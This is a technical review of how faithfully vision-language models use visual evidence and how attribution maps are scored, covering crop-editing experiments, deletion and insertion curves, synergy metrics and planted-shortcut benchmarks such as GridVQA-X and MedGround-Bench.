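They tested nine VLMs on a benchmark with pictures that contradict common knowledge. Accuracy was 96% for the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB and 15% for the tenth with the highest. This shows that the score detects answers driven by a prior, but the benchmark makes that fairly easy. When the picture contradicts the prior, an answer close to the text-only one is nearly always wrong. If the picture shows an ordinary yellow banana, it agrees with the prior, so a high LPB would not indicate an error.

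Adding the score to the training objective also raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across eight models. Using it to revise the prompt corrected 30.2% of wrong answers, compared with 1.9% for a fixed neutral addition to the prompt.

### Editing visual reasoning

Some newer VLMs include images in their reasoning. They write text, request an enlarged crop of part of the image, and continue with the crop added to their input. The crops look like evidence for the answer, and *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the answer depends on them.

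They used two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which had learned to crop through reinforcement learning. The test questions came from V* Bench and HR-Bench, which ask about small details in high-resolution photographs. The researchers made two kinds of change:

- To corrupt the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake that supported a wrong answer, such as the wrong colour for the object in question.
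- To corrupt the image, they replaced the crop with a different part of the picture that overlapped very little with the original.

In each case, they left the other part of the reasoning alone, let the model finish and measured the change in accuracy:

effect = accuracy after the change − accuracy without it

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether each crop was relevant and sufficient. A crop counts as relevant if GPT-4o judges that it supports everything in the model's answer. It counts as sufficient if GPT-4o answers the question correctly when given only the question, the crop and its coordinates. They ran each judgement five times and took the majority result.

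The table shows the results on V* Bench. The last column is a third model, which Liu and colleagues trained to choose better crops.

| | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | Trained for better crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reasoning unchanged (%) | 89.0 | 87.4 | 91.1 |
| Effect of a mistake in the text (points) | −13.1 | −8.2 | −17.8 |
| Effect of a wrong crop (points) | −1.0 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Relevant crops (%) | 50.0 | 26.2 | 61.3 |
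| Sufficient crops (%) | 59.4 | 41.0 | 75.9 |

With the crop replaced, DeepEyes answered a net two fewer of 191 questions correctly, and Pixel-Reasoner three fewer of 183. On V* Bench and both versions of HR-Bench, a wrong crop had no statistically significant average effect on either model, while a textual mistake had a significant average effect in every case. Replacing the crops with random noise had similarly small effects.

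Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence, but the experiment supports only the claim that the models rarely need the crop to answer. They still have the original photograph and may have used it to answer. Where the unchanged text already states what the crop showed, the crop could also have influenced the answer through that text.

The two changes are also unequal because the mistake in the text suggests a particular wrong answer, while a randomly chosen crop usually shows something unrelated. A fairer comparison would use a crop that supports a wrong answer, such as one of a similar object in another colour.

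*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several later studies with similar findings. When models are trained to use such tools, these studies attribute most of the improvement to the models' own abilities rather than to the images the tools return.

### What a judge's "sufficient" establishes

Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements against human labels. The two agreed on about 90% of the V* Bench crops for both relevance and sufficiency, but agreement was lower for questions about how two objects are arranged. On those questions, GPT-4o rated 55% of the specially trained model's crops sufficient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as an alternative judge, rated 37% sufficient and the human annotators rated 38% sufficient. The trained model still ranked first overall with either judge and the human labels.

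The judge may rate a crop "insufficient" because it missed a detail that the crop contains. In one training experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded crops for being sufficient but not for being small, and the model learned to select almost the entire picture, usually twice. The whole picture contains the answer to every question, yet GPT-4o answered only 58% of the V* Bench questions correctly from these crops. It probably missed many of the small details that the questions ask about.

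A rating of "sufficient" means that another model can answer from the crop, not that the tested model used it or even could have answered from it. For example, Liu and colleagues started from Pixel-Reasoner's training method and rewarded crops that a judge found both sufficient and small. The share of sufficient crops rose from 41% to 76%, but a wrong crop still reduced the model's correct answers by a net of only seven out of 191, while a mistake in the text reduced them by 34.

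Judges can also rate the text of a visual explanation. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) has a judge label each sentence about the picture as faithful unless it contradicts the image on a point that matters to the question. Here, "faithful" means that the sentence describes the image accurately, not that it reflects the model's reasons for its answer.

A model that can answer from a helper image alone may not need that image when it also has the original. *SelfThinker* (2026) trained a VLM using helper images and tested it on 1,092 visual-search problems. The model solved 96.5% of them with only the helper image, 98.9% with only the original, and 99.0% with both, so removing the helper image made almost no difference to its accuracy.

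## Deletion, insertion and synergy: scoring attribution maps

The crop experiments test whether a model's answer depends on one region of a picture. An attribution map is more detailed: it ranks every patch, and often every word, by how much the answer depended on it. Shapley values give this ranking but require many runs of the model, so researchers have developed faster explainers. Different explainers often produce different maps for the same answer. To choose between maps, researchers usually hide the patches in the order each map ranks them and record how the model's confidence changes.

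### How the explainers work

The simplest explainers use gradients. The gradient of the answer's score f with respect to a pixel x_i measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Input × gradient multiplies this number by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a black picture b to the real one:

e_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i between b and x

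Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, notes that gradients fluctuate strongly from layer to layer in deep networks, which makes the maps speckled.

Grad-CAM uses a layer inside the network, where each position p in a grid has an activation a_c(p) for every channel c. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions to get a weight w_c, then scores each position as Σ w_c a_c(p). The resulting map is smoother but coarse.

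Attention rollout scores input tokens from attention weights, without using gradients. It averages the weights over all heads in each layer, mixes the resulting matrix equally with the identity matrix to represent what each token keeps from the layer before, and multiplies the results across layers. The row for the answer's position then gives each input token's share. The method can't distinguish a patch that supports the answer from one that counts against it, because attention weights are never negative.

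AttnLRP starts from the answer's logit and distributes it backwards through the network, using rules that keep the total roughly constant from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass for each output token.

Two other explainers, TAM and LLaVA-CAM, were designed for VLMs. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes TAM as applying the logit lens to the visual tokens. If the model writes "umbrella", each patch's score is the logit for "umbrella" at that patch, corrected for patterns that come from earlier words. LLaVA-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but smooths the gradients over many samples.

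### Deletion and insertion on four patches

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves for image classifiers in *RISE*. They wanted a test that didn't rely on outlines drawn by people, because a classifier may recognise a cow by the grass around it, which an outline of the cow leaves out.

The deletion test hides patches from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plots the probability of the original answer. With a good map, the probability falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

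Suppose an attribution map ranks a picture's four patches in the order cup, handle, table, wall. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer "red".

| Patches hidden or revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Each area is a quarter of the sum of the five probabilities, with the first and last halved. The deletion area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05), or about 0.34.

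If both tests hide patches in the same way, reversing the map's ranking swaps the two areas, because hiding the lowest-ranked patches first produces the same pictures as revealing the highest-ranked ones first. A random order therefore has the same average area on both tests. This makes insertion minus deletion a convenient single score, which is 0.35 for this map, −0.35 for the reversed one and zero on average for a random one.

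Petsiuk and colleagues found that how patches are hidden matters. If an oval region appears on a plain grey canvas, a classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, which begins close to the original image, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion, which begins far from it.

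For models that write text, researchers replace the class probability with the likelihood of the written answer. The form of this measure varies, and scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *DEX-AR* (2026), for example, uses perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less likely, so a larger area under the deletion curve is better.

### Masked pictures are unlike training pictures

A half-hidden picture is also unlike anything in most models' training data, so a drop in the model's confidence may be due to the missing evidence or just to the strangeness of the input.

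In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar input can lower a classifier's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way scored 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first classifier's accuracy fell mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

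ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and test images, then trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls. By this test, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. But the new model may learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so ROAR partly measures what the images contain instead of what the original model relied on. If several parts of an image carry the same evidence, accuracy may also not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also favours blurry maps. Retraining a VLM with billions of parameters for every attribution method would be impractical.

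Comparing each map with a random one is a safeguard that takes less compute. Unusual inputs affect both scores, but not equally, because a compact map leaves one large hole in the image while a random map leaves many small ones.

### When the text can replace the image

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, raise a second objection that is specific to models with two kinds of input. Suppose the question alone lets the model give its answer with probability 1. Hiding or revealing patches then doesn't change this probability. Every map therefore gets a deletion area of 1, the worst possible score, and an insertion area of 1, the best possible score, so insertion minus deletion is always zero.

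This argument is correct. The flat curve can't rank the maps, but it does show that the model doesn't need the picture to answer.

A flat curve also doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the text. Ky and colleagues illustrate their point with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and a box that a person drew around the racket. The model's confidence barely fell as the contents of the box disappeared. The rest of the picture may have been enough for a "yes", as it probably was when Lan and colleagues blacked out objects in POPE photographs. The box also marks what a person finds plausible as evidence, so it can't serve as a perfect map of what the model used.

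To see how much the problem matters in practice, Ky and colleagues tested eight explainers and a random map on three VLMs, using RePOPE, CV-Bench and MMStar. They ranked the nine maps by insertion minus deletion, once by masking patches and once by masking words. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.06, where τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. They agreed on 17 of the 36 pairs of maps.

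Ky and colleagues call this an evaluation collapse. But an explainer may be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, so the two rankings could differ even if both tests worked perfectly. Nine maps are also too few for a precise estimate. On MMStar, τ was 0.50 (p = 0.08).

Two results in the detailed tables suggest that something other than redundancy contributed. For Qwen2.5-VL, every explainer's image score was within 0.008 of zero on all three suites. The scores also varied from item to item about as much as the random map's, though they should have varied little if redundant text had flattened the curves. The maps may have ordered the patches no better than chance, perhaps because they didn't match how the software stores patches.

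The other odd result is the random map's text score of −0.63 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE. A random order should average about zero. Perhaps the software reused the same order for every question, since nearly all of POPE's questions follow one template.

### The interaction formula

Ky and colleagues propose to measure what the image and the text contribute together. In the cup example from the discussion of Shapley values, the joint effect is the probability of "red" with both inputs, minus its probability with each input alone, plus its probability with neither:

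0.85 − 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50

The Shapley interaction index calculates this quantity for one patch and one word, given every possible set S of other patches and words that the model might also receive, and takes a weighted average:

Δ(S) = v(S with both) − v(S with the patch) − v(S with the word) + v(S)

The exact index is out of reach for a VLM with about 2,000 patches and words. Synergistic faithfulness instead follows the order of the map. Let I_k and T_k be the top-ranked fraction k of the image and the text, and let ∅ stand for an input that is completely hidden. At each step, the metric calculates one joint effect for deletion and one for insertion:

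D(k) = f(I − I_k, T − T_k) − f(I − I_k, T) − f(I, T − T_k) + f(I, T)

N(k) = f(I_k, T_k) − f(I_k, ∅) − f(∅, T_k) + f(∅, ∅)

The final score is the average of the areas under D and N. Ky and colleagues hide patches by blurring them heavily, which should reduce the problem of strange inputs. They replace words with padding tokens, which do not normally appear in the middle of a question.

To validate the metric, they compared it with the exact interaction index on 200 items. They made the index computable by reducing the input to eight players, which have only 256 subsets. One player was the top-ranked patches, another was the top-ranked words, and the other six were groups that mixed the remaining patches and words. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92, and the new metric took 11 seconds per item, compared with 281 for the index.

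Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. N(k) is the joint effect when none of the six background groups is visible, and D(k) is the joint effect when all six are. Both are terms in the index, and together they have two sevenths of its total weight. The correlation shows that the metric is a good proxy for the index in the eight-player version, but not that a high index means a faithful map. The correlation was almost as high for random maps (0.90) as for all the maps together.

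### The leaderboard

The table gives each explainer's synergistic faithfulness, averaged over the three models. Grad × rollout is a version of attention rollout that weights attention by gradients.

| Explainer | CV-Bench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Grad × rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
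| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

The random map scores well above zero because any order eventually reveals or hides the evidence in both inputs. AttnLRP scores 0.029 higher than the random map, and TAM scores 0.008 higher. With thousands of test items, both differences are statistically clear, but they are small compared with the differences between models. On RePOPE, for example, the random map scored 0.126 with the InternVL model, while AttnLRP scored 0.032 with LLaVA-1.5.

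Ky and colleagues conclude that the explainers designed for VLMs highlight whatever stands out in a picture, whether or not the model used it. In one example, the question is how many scarves there are, and both TAM and LLaVA-CAM highlight a bright red mat on the ground.

The benchmark may also put TAM at a disadvantage. TAM highlights patches whose hidden states resemble the word the model wrote. This makes sense for "umbrella", but the answers here were "Yes", "No" or an option letter, and there is little reason for a patch showing a scarf to resemble the letter B. Liang and colleagues tested image captions, where the words name objects, by comparing maps from Qwen2-VL-2B with outlines drawn by people. TAM scored 39.1 out of 100 and AttnLRP 16.7. This comparison measures plausibility, but it suggests that TAM's results depend heavily on the kind of word being explained.

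### Testing the metric on models with known needs

The formulas can be checked on a picture with four patches and a question with four words, where only one patch and one word matter. A correct map ranks that patch and word first, and a reversed map ranks them last.

Suppose a model answers with probability 1 if it receives both the patch and the word, and 0 otherwise. With a correct map, the first deletion step gives D = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and the first insertion step gives N = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Both stay at 1 for the remaining steps, so the score is 0.875, close to the maximum.

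For a model in which either the patch or the word alone is enough, the first deletion step gives D = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the first insertion step gives N = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The correct map scores −0.875. With the reversed map, D and N stay at zero until the final step, so it scores −0.125. The metric therefore ranks the reversed map above the correct one.

The next table adds a model that needs only the patch. It also includes two simpler scores, each calculated as insertion minus deletion. The image test hides only patches, while the joint test hides equal fractions of patches and words at each step.

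| The model needs | Image test, correct map | Synergy, correct map | Synergy, reversed map | Joint test, correct map | Joint test, reversed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Either | 0 | −0.875 | −0.125 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| The patch alone | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

Synergistic faithfulness doesn't solve the redundancy problem that motivated it. When evidence is redundant, the image test gives every map the same score, while the new metric gives a lower score to maps that highlight that evidence. The new metric also gives every map a score of zero when the answer depends on the image alone, a case the image test handles well. Such answers are rare in question answering, because the question usually defines the task. They are more common with fixed prompts such as "Describe this image", which is partly why Ky and colleagues left out captioning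 suites.

The joint test, by contrast, gives the correct map the better score in all three cases. It can't distinguish between the cases, but the synergy formulas already use its curves, so reporting them would require no extra computation.

The leaderboard may still be a fair comparison for items that need both inputs. The average scores are positive, so these items seem to outweigh the redundant ones. But the standard deviations, 0.10 to 0.14 overall, are about as large as the averages or larger, so many items could have negative scores. Researchers could separate the items that need both inputs from the redundant ones by first checking what the model answers with each input alone. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) sorts answers this way. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, that input is decisive. If each input reproduces it alone, either is sufficient. If neither does, the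 model needs both.

### Small masks and fixed responses

Most new explainers still rely on deletion and insertion, adapted for models that write text. Liang and colleagues, whose method ERCR refines TAM, hide only 10%, 20% or 30% of the image. They also keep the written response fixed, since the steps would be hard to compare if the model switched to a different sentence. For the word "cows" in a caption, they supply all the earlier words and measure only how the log-probability of "cows" changes.

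With Qwen2-VL-2B, hiding the top-ranked 30% of the picture lowered the word's log-probability by 2.40 for ERCR, 2.18 for TAM and 1.96 for CAM, an earlier method related to Grad-CAM. This made the word about 11, 9 and 7 times less likely, respectively. The comparison doesn't include a random map, so it is unclear how much of each drop would come from hiding any 30% of the picture.

Small masks help with deletion because the picture stays close to the original, but they hurt insertion, where revealing 10% of the picture leaves 90% hidden. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, ran both tests at 5%, 15% and 30% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using a scale on which a blank image scores 0 and the full image 100. On COCO captions, revealing 5% of the pixels gave scores between −0.12 and 0.06 for all seven explainers, so the test hardly distinguished them. On a second dataset, every score at 5% was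 negative, which means the partial picture made the response less likely than a blank one did. Deletion at 5% was more informative on the captions, where the score fell to 71.0 for their own method, 76.4 for AttnLRP and 83.9 for TAM.

Fixing the response also brings back a form of redundancy. After "a herd of", the word "cows" is fairly likely whatever the picture shows, so the earlier words can keep its probability high even when the visual evidence is removed.

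### Tracing evidence through a chain of reasoning

This problem grows when a model reasons in writing before it answers. A patch may affect an early sentence, which affects a later one, which determines the answer. VTRACE, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, introduced in September 2026, tries to follow all such routes. It first estimates the direct contribution of every token to every later one and collects the results in a matrix W. It then adds up the paths of every length:

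R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum has a last term because influence only runs forwards. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge" in the reasoning, and "badge" contributes 0.6 to the answer. The patch's total contribution to the answer is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.4. In one real example, the patch with an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by its direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by the sum of all its paths.

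VTRACE also rescales the scores so that patches and words can be ranked together. It hides the whole image, the whole question and then both, and uses Shapley values to set the total score for the patches and the total for the words.

For the evaluation, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote its reasoning and answer once, and the researchers kept this text fixed while they hid parts of the input in up to 20 steps. The table shows areas on MMStar for VTRACE and four of the seven explainers they compared it with. FlashTrace also follows evidence through the reasoning, but only for a limited number of steps. ReAGent replaces input words and measures the effect.

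| Explainer | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| ReAGent | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |

VTRACE had the best score in every column and on the five other suites. The joint columns are more useful when image and text are redundant, because the test can remove both sources of evidence.

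The areas are a weaker measure of how much the model relied on its input, because Yuan and colleagues rescale each curve to run from 1 for the full input to 0 for the hidden one. If hiding the whole picture lowers the likelihood of the response only from 0.80 to 0.78, the rescaled curve looks the same as if the likelihood had fallen to zero. They also force each curve to move in only one direction, which lowers deletion areas and raises insertion areas even for an uninformative map. The size of this effect is unknown because none of the seven other explainers is a random map.

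Because the reasoning text is held fixed, the test provides limited evidence about the answer. As in the crop experiments, the model may reach the answer from what that text already states. The score is also averaged over every token of the response, and few of those tokens belong to the final answer. The areas therefore mainly measure how well a map explains the wording of the reasoning.

The comparison between versions of VTRACE is less affected by these choices, since all are tested with the same fixed text and rescaling. Without the sum over paths, the joint insertion area fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and the deletion area rose from 0.187 to 0.273. Leaving out the rescaling of patches and words changed the areas only to 0.602 and 0.200. Most of the method's advantage on this test thus comes from the sum over paths, which follows the evidence through the reasoning.

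## GridVQA-X: testing explainers on models whose reasoning is known

An attribution map that highlights the objects named in a question can still misrepresent the model's reasoning. Suppose the question is how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle, and the model counts every red square in the picture. If all the red squares are to the left of the circle, its answer will be correct. A map that highlights the squares and the circle will suggest spatial reasoning, although the model did not use the circle. To detect such errors, researchers need models whose reasoning they know in advance.

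### Pointing and overlap

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. The explainer draws a map for an object in a photograph and scores a hit if the map's highest point falls on that object or within 15 pixels of it. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% on VOC07, an older photo collection, and 27.7% on COCO, whose photographs are more crowded. The best explainer in the study scored 85.1% on VOC07 and 53.8% on COCO.

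Another common test draws a box around the strongest part of the map and compares it with a box drawn by a person. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The threshold for success is usually an IoU of 0.5. The two tests favour different maps. The version of Zhang and colleagues' explainer that scored highest in the pointing game failed the overlap test on 57.0% of photographs, while another version failed on 38.7%. The first version did worse because it usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object.

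Both tests measure plausibility. In one photograph, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, which counts as a miss. Zhang and colleagues explain that faucets and sinks often appear together. If the classifier had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was faithful despite the miss.

### CLEVR-XAI

Computer-generated pictures give researchers more control over what a model can use. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated 10,000 CLEVR pictures on a plain grey background, with an exact outline of every object. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the sphere's pixels form the mask. The main score is relevance mass accuracy:

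mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole picture

Arras and colleagues tested ten explainers on a small network that answered 98.2% of such questions correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that AttnLRP extends, scored 0.85. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when it started from a grey image, but only 0.27 when it started from the usual black one. Grad-CAM scored 0.09. These scores are somewhat inflated because they chose each explainer's best settings on the benchmark itself.

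A low score could still mean that the network used another part of the image, such as the sphere's shadow. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which a network can answer only from the object itself. Because the scores barely changed, Arras and colleagues concluded that the network relies on the right object for every type of question. This argument is partly circular, since it uses the explainers' maps to justify the masks used to score the explainers.

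Planting a shortcut in the training data avoids the circularity. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models that verifiably relied on planted signals in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Three kinds of explanation, including attribution maps, failed to reveal a signal that the user didn't already know about, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that did not use it.

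### Grids, anchors and look-alikes

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) extended this approach to shortcuts that involve both image and text. Each picture is a grid of coloured shapes. A question has a target, which the model must find or count, and usually one to three anchors, which show where to look. The number of anchors is the question's depth. Some questions identify objects by colour alone, some by shape alone and some by both. Others have no spatial condition ("Is there any red circle?") or compare two counts. Grids are sparse or dense.

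The researchers generated two datasets. In the pure set, the grids for spatial questions include look-alikes, which are objects that match the target's description but are in the wrong place. In the spurious set, every object that matches the description is in the right place, so a model can ignore the spatial condition and always answer correctly. Here are grids invented to illustrate the difference, for the question "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?"

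| | Pure set | Spurious set |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares left of the circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red squares elsewhere | 3 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 2 |
| Answer from counting every red square | 5 | 2 |

Belsare and colleagues trained a separate MDETR model on each dataset. The model trained on the pure set (the spatial model) has to find the blue circle and check which red squares are to its left. On the first grid, a faithful map for this model should highlight the circle and the two red squares to its left. The model trained on the spurious set (the shortcut model) only has to find red squares, so a faithful map for it should highlight all five squares on that grid but not the circle.

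It is less clear whether the spatial model's map should give any relevance to the three squares on the right. The model has to check these squares to rule them out, so a faithful map could give them some. Belsare and colleagues consider any relevance there unfaithful, arguing that changing a look-alike cannot change the correct answer. This is true if one of the squares turns green, but moving one to the left of the circle changes the answer to 3.

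### Questions with several conditions

A question with two anchors allows another shortcut, which is to apply one condition and ignore the other. Take "How many red squares are left of the blue circle and above the green triangle?" Let V₁ be the cells left of the circle and V₂ the cells above the triangle. The correct squares lie in both regions. For each condition k, the generator finds the cells that satisfy all the other conditions but not k:

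C_k = (intersection of all V_i with i ≠ k) \ V_k

It then puts at least one red square in each C_k. If two squares satisfy both conditions, and one more lies in each of C₁ and C₂, a model that ignores either the circle or the triangle counts three squares instead of two. With three anchors, a model that ignores one still counts every correct square plus at least one wrong one, so its total is always too high.

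The guarantee has two gaps. The generator skips C_k when no cell satisfies its definition, and in one dense set of two-anchor counting questions, ignoring an anchor still gave the right answer about 16–17% of the time. When a question asks whether a red square exists, an extra square changes the answer only if the correct answer is "no".

### What the explainers found

Belsare and colleagues tested three explainers that produce maps. MultiSHAP calculates the Shapley interaction index for pairs of patches and words. DIME separates the effect of each input alone from their joint effect. The version of MultiViz they used relies on gradients. The masks contain the targets and anchors. The table gives averages over the 38 question sets in the detailed results, with each model tested on its own kind of data.

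| Explainer | Mass accuracy, spatial model | Mass accuracy, shortcut model | IoU, spatial model | IoU, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSHAP | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| DIME | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Belsare and colleagues conclude that all three explainers fail to distinguish spatial reasoning from the shortcut, and that MultiSHAP even favours the shortcut model. The low IoU scores of MultiViz and DIME clearly show that they fail to locate the relevant objects. But the mass accuracies are weak evidence about the shortcut, because a perfect explainer would score 1 for both models. In the spurious set, all the red squares are inside the mask, so a map that highlights only them would have a mass accuracy of 1, but an IoU below 1 because it leaves out the circle. MultiSHAP's scores fit this pattern, with higher mass accuracy and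 lower IoU for the shortcut model.

Even that pattern may be unrelated to the shortcut. On counting questions without a spatial condition, which both models should answer the same way, MultiSHAP's mass accuracy was 0.68 for the spatial model and 0.80 for the shortcut model. A fairer test would compare the two models' maps for the same pure grids and measure the relevance of the circle and the look-alikes separately. Belsare and colleagues ran the shortcut model on the pure set, but their detailed tables don't include this comparison.

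In the GridVQA-X tests, MultiSHAP also highlighted look-alikes when explaining the spatial model. Its mass accuracy for that model was 0.67 on counting questions but 0.41 on existence questions, where there are fewer targets to highlight. This may be partly because Shapley methods also test grids in which the blue circle is hidden, and the spatial model may then count every red square.

Two other methods give a single number for how much the image and text interact. EMAP approximates a model's predictions as closely as it can by adding an image part to a text part, and attributes the rest to interaction. It attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. Belsare and colleagues call this a hallucination, but a high score is reasonable because the shortcut requires both inputs. The model needs the question to know to count red squares, and the image to count them.

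Belsare and colleagues also expected interaction to increase with the number of anchors. But on counting questions that specify both colour and shape, EMAP's score for the spatial model fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three. The score from InterSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, fell from 0.921 to 0.629. The researchers' expectation is questionable, because a question with one anchor already requires both inputs. Extra anchors also leave less room for targets. In one set of sparse three-anchor questions, 37.2% of the answers are "1", so a model can predict more of them without any interaction.

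### How well the models' reasoning is known

The shortcut model's scores are strong evidence that it ignores spatial conditions. It scored 100% on its own kind of data but 49% on the pure set, where it answered every question about simple attributes correctly but scored 0–36% on spatial counting questions. On spatial existence questions it scored 46–62%, about what one would expect from a model that answers "yes" whenever it finds a matching object anywhere.

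These scores don't rule out the blue circle having an effect on the model's output. Before learning to answer questions, MDETR learned to draw boxes around the objects that a question mentions, which Belsare and colleagues call explanation-guided training. If the shortcut model learned to locate anchors at this stage, they may still influence its answers slightly. The main text describes identical loss functions for the two models, but an appendix describes adjusting the box-drawing loss to make the models diverge. Hiding or recolouring the circle and measuring the change in the answer's probability would show whether the circle affects the answer. The paper's causal argument concerns the correct answer to a question and doesn't involve such a test on the trained models.

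The spatial model scored 100% on 37 of the 38 question sets and 98% on the other, so it must apply the spatial conditions. It could do this by finding the circle and searching to its left, or by comparing every red square with the circle. The second procedure would give the look-alikes a larger role. Accuracy doesn't show which procedure it uses, so the model's reasoning is known only in outline.

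### From grids to pretrained models

Results from these models may not carry over to large VLMs, which learn from varied photographs and mostly without being trained to draw boxes. Qwen3-VL-30B scored only 6–38% on the spatial counting questions in the pure set, so its reasoning differs from the spatial model's. Belsare and colleagues acknowledge that flat grids lack the noise of real pictures and that their questions cover little beyond spatial relations. Their ranking also cannot be compared with the large-model results of Yuan and colleagues, who introduced VTRACE, because none of the eight explainers in that study was tested on the grids.

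Planted shortcuts can also be used to test explainers on photographs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted shortcuts at four different rates and checked whether explainers gave real concepts less credit as classifiers relied on those concepts less. On photographs of faces, one explainer, PCBM, gave them more credit instead, with a correlation of −0.84 between this credit and the classifier's accuracy without the shortcut. But these classifiers were trained for the test, and planting a shortcut in a large VLM would require further training, which would produce a different model.

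### Chest X-rays with one finding removed

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, took existing VLMs and looked for individual answers that depend on a known region. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, from May 2026, uses three collections of chest X-rays in which experts drew boxes around abnormalities. Six open models answered questions of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" The researchers kept an answer only if it passed three checks:

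1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit, an image-editing model, removes the finding from the expert's box.
3. The answer stays the same after two separate edits to everything outside the box.

A model that always said "yes" would pass the first check, because every question asks about a finding that the experts marked. Even so, about half of the direct answers failed it. The other two checks removed about nine in ten of the rest, leaving 1,880 of about 37,000 direct answers, or roughly 5%. Another 2,060 answers passed all three checks when the models reasoned in writing first. Failing a check doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, since RadEdit may not have removed the finding completely.

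Xiong and colleagues tested eleven existing methods and their own, MedFocus. For MedFocus and six of the others, the table gives the average IoU with the experts' boxes for direct answers, in per cent. Occlusion hides one small square at a time. "Prompting with MedSAM" prompts the model to name the relevant region, which a segmentation program then outlines.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
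|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
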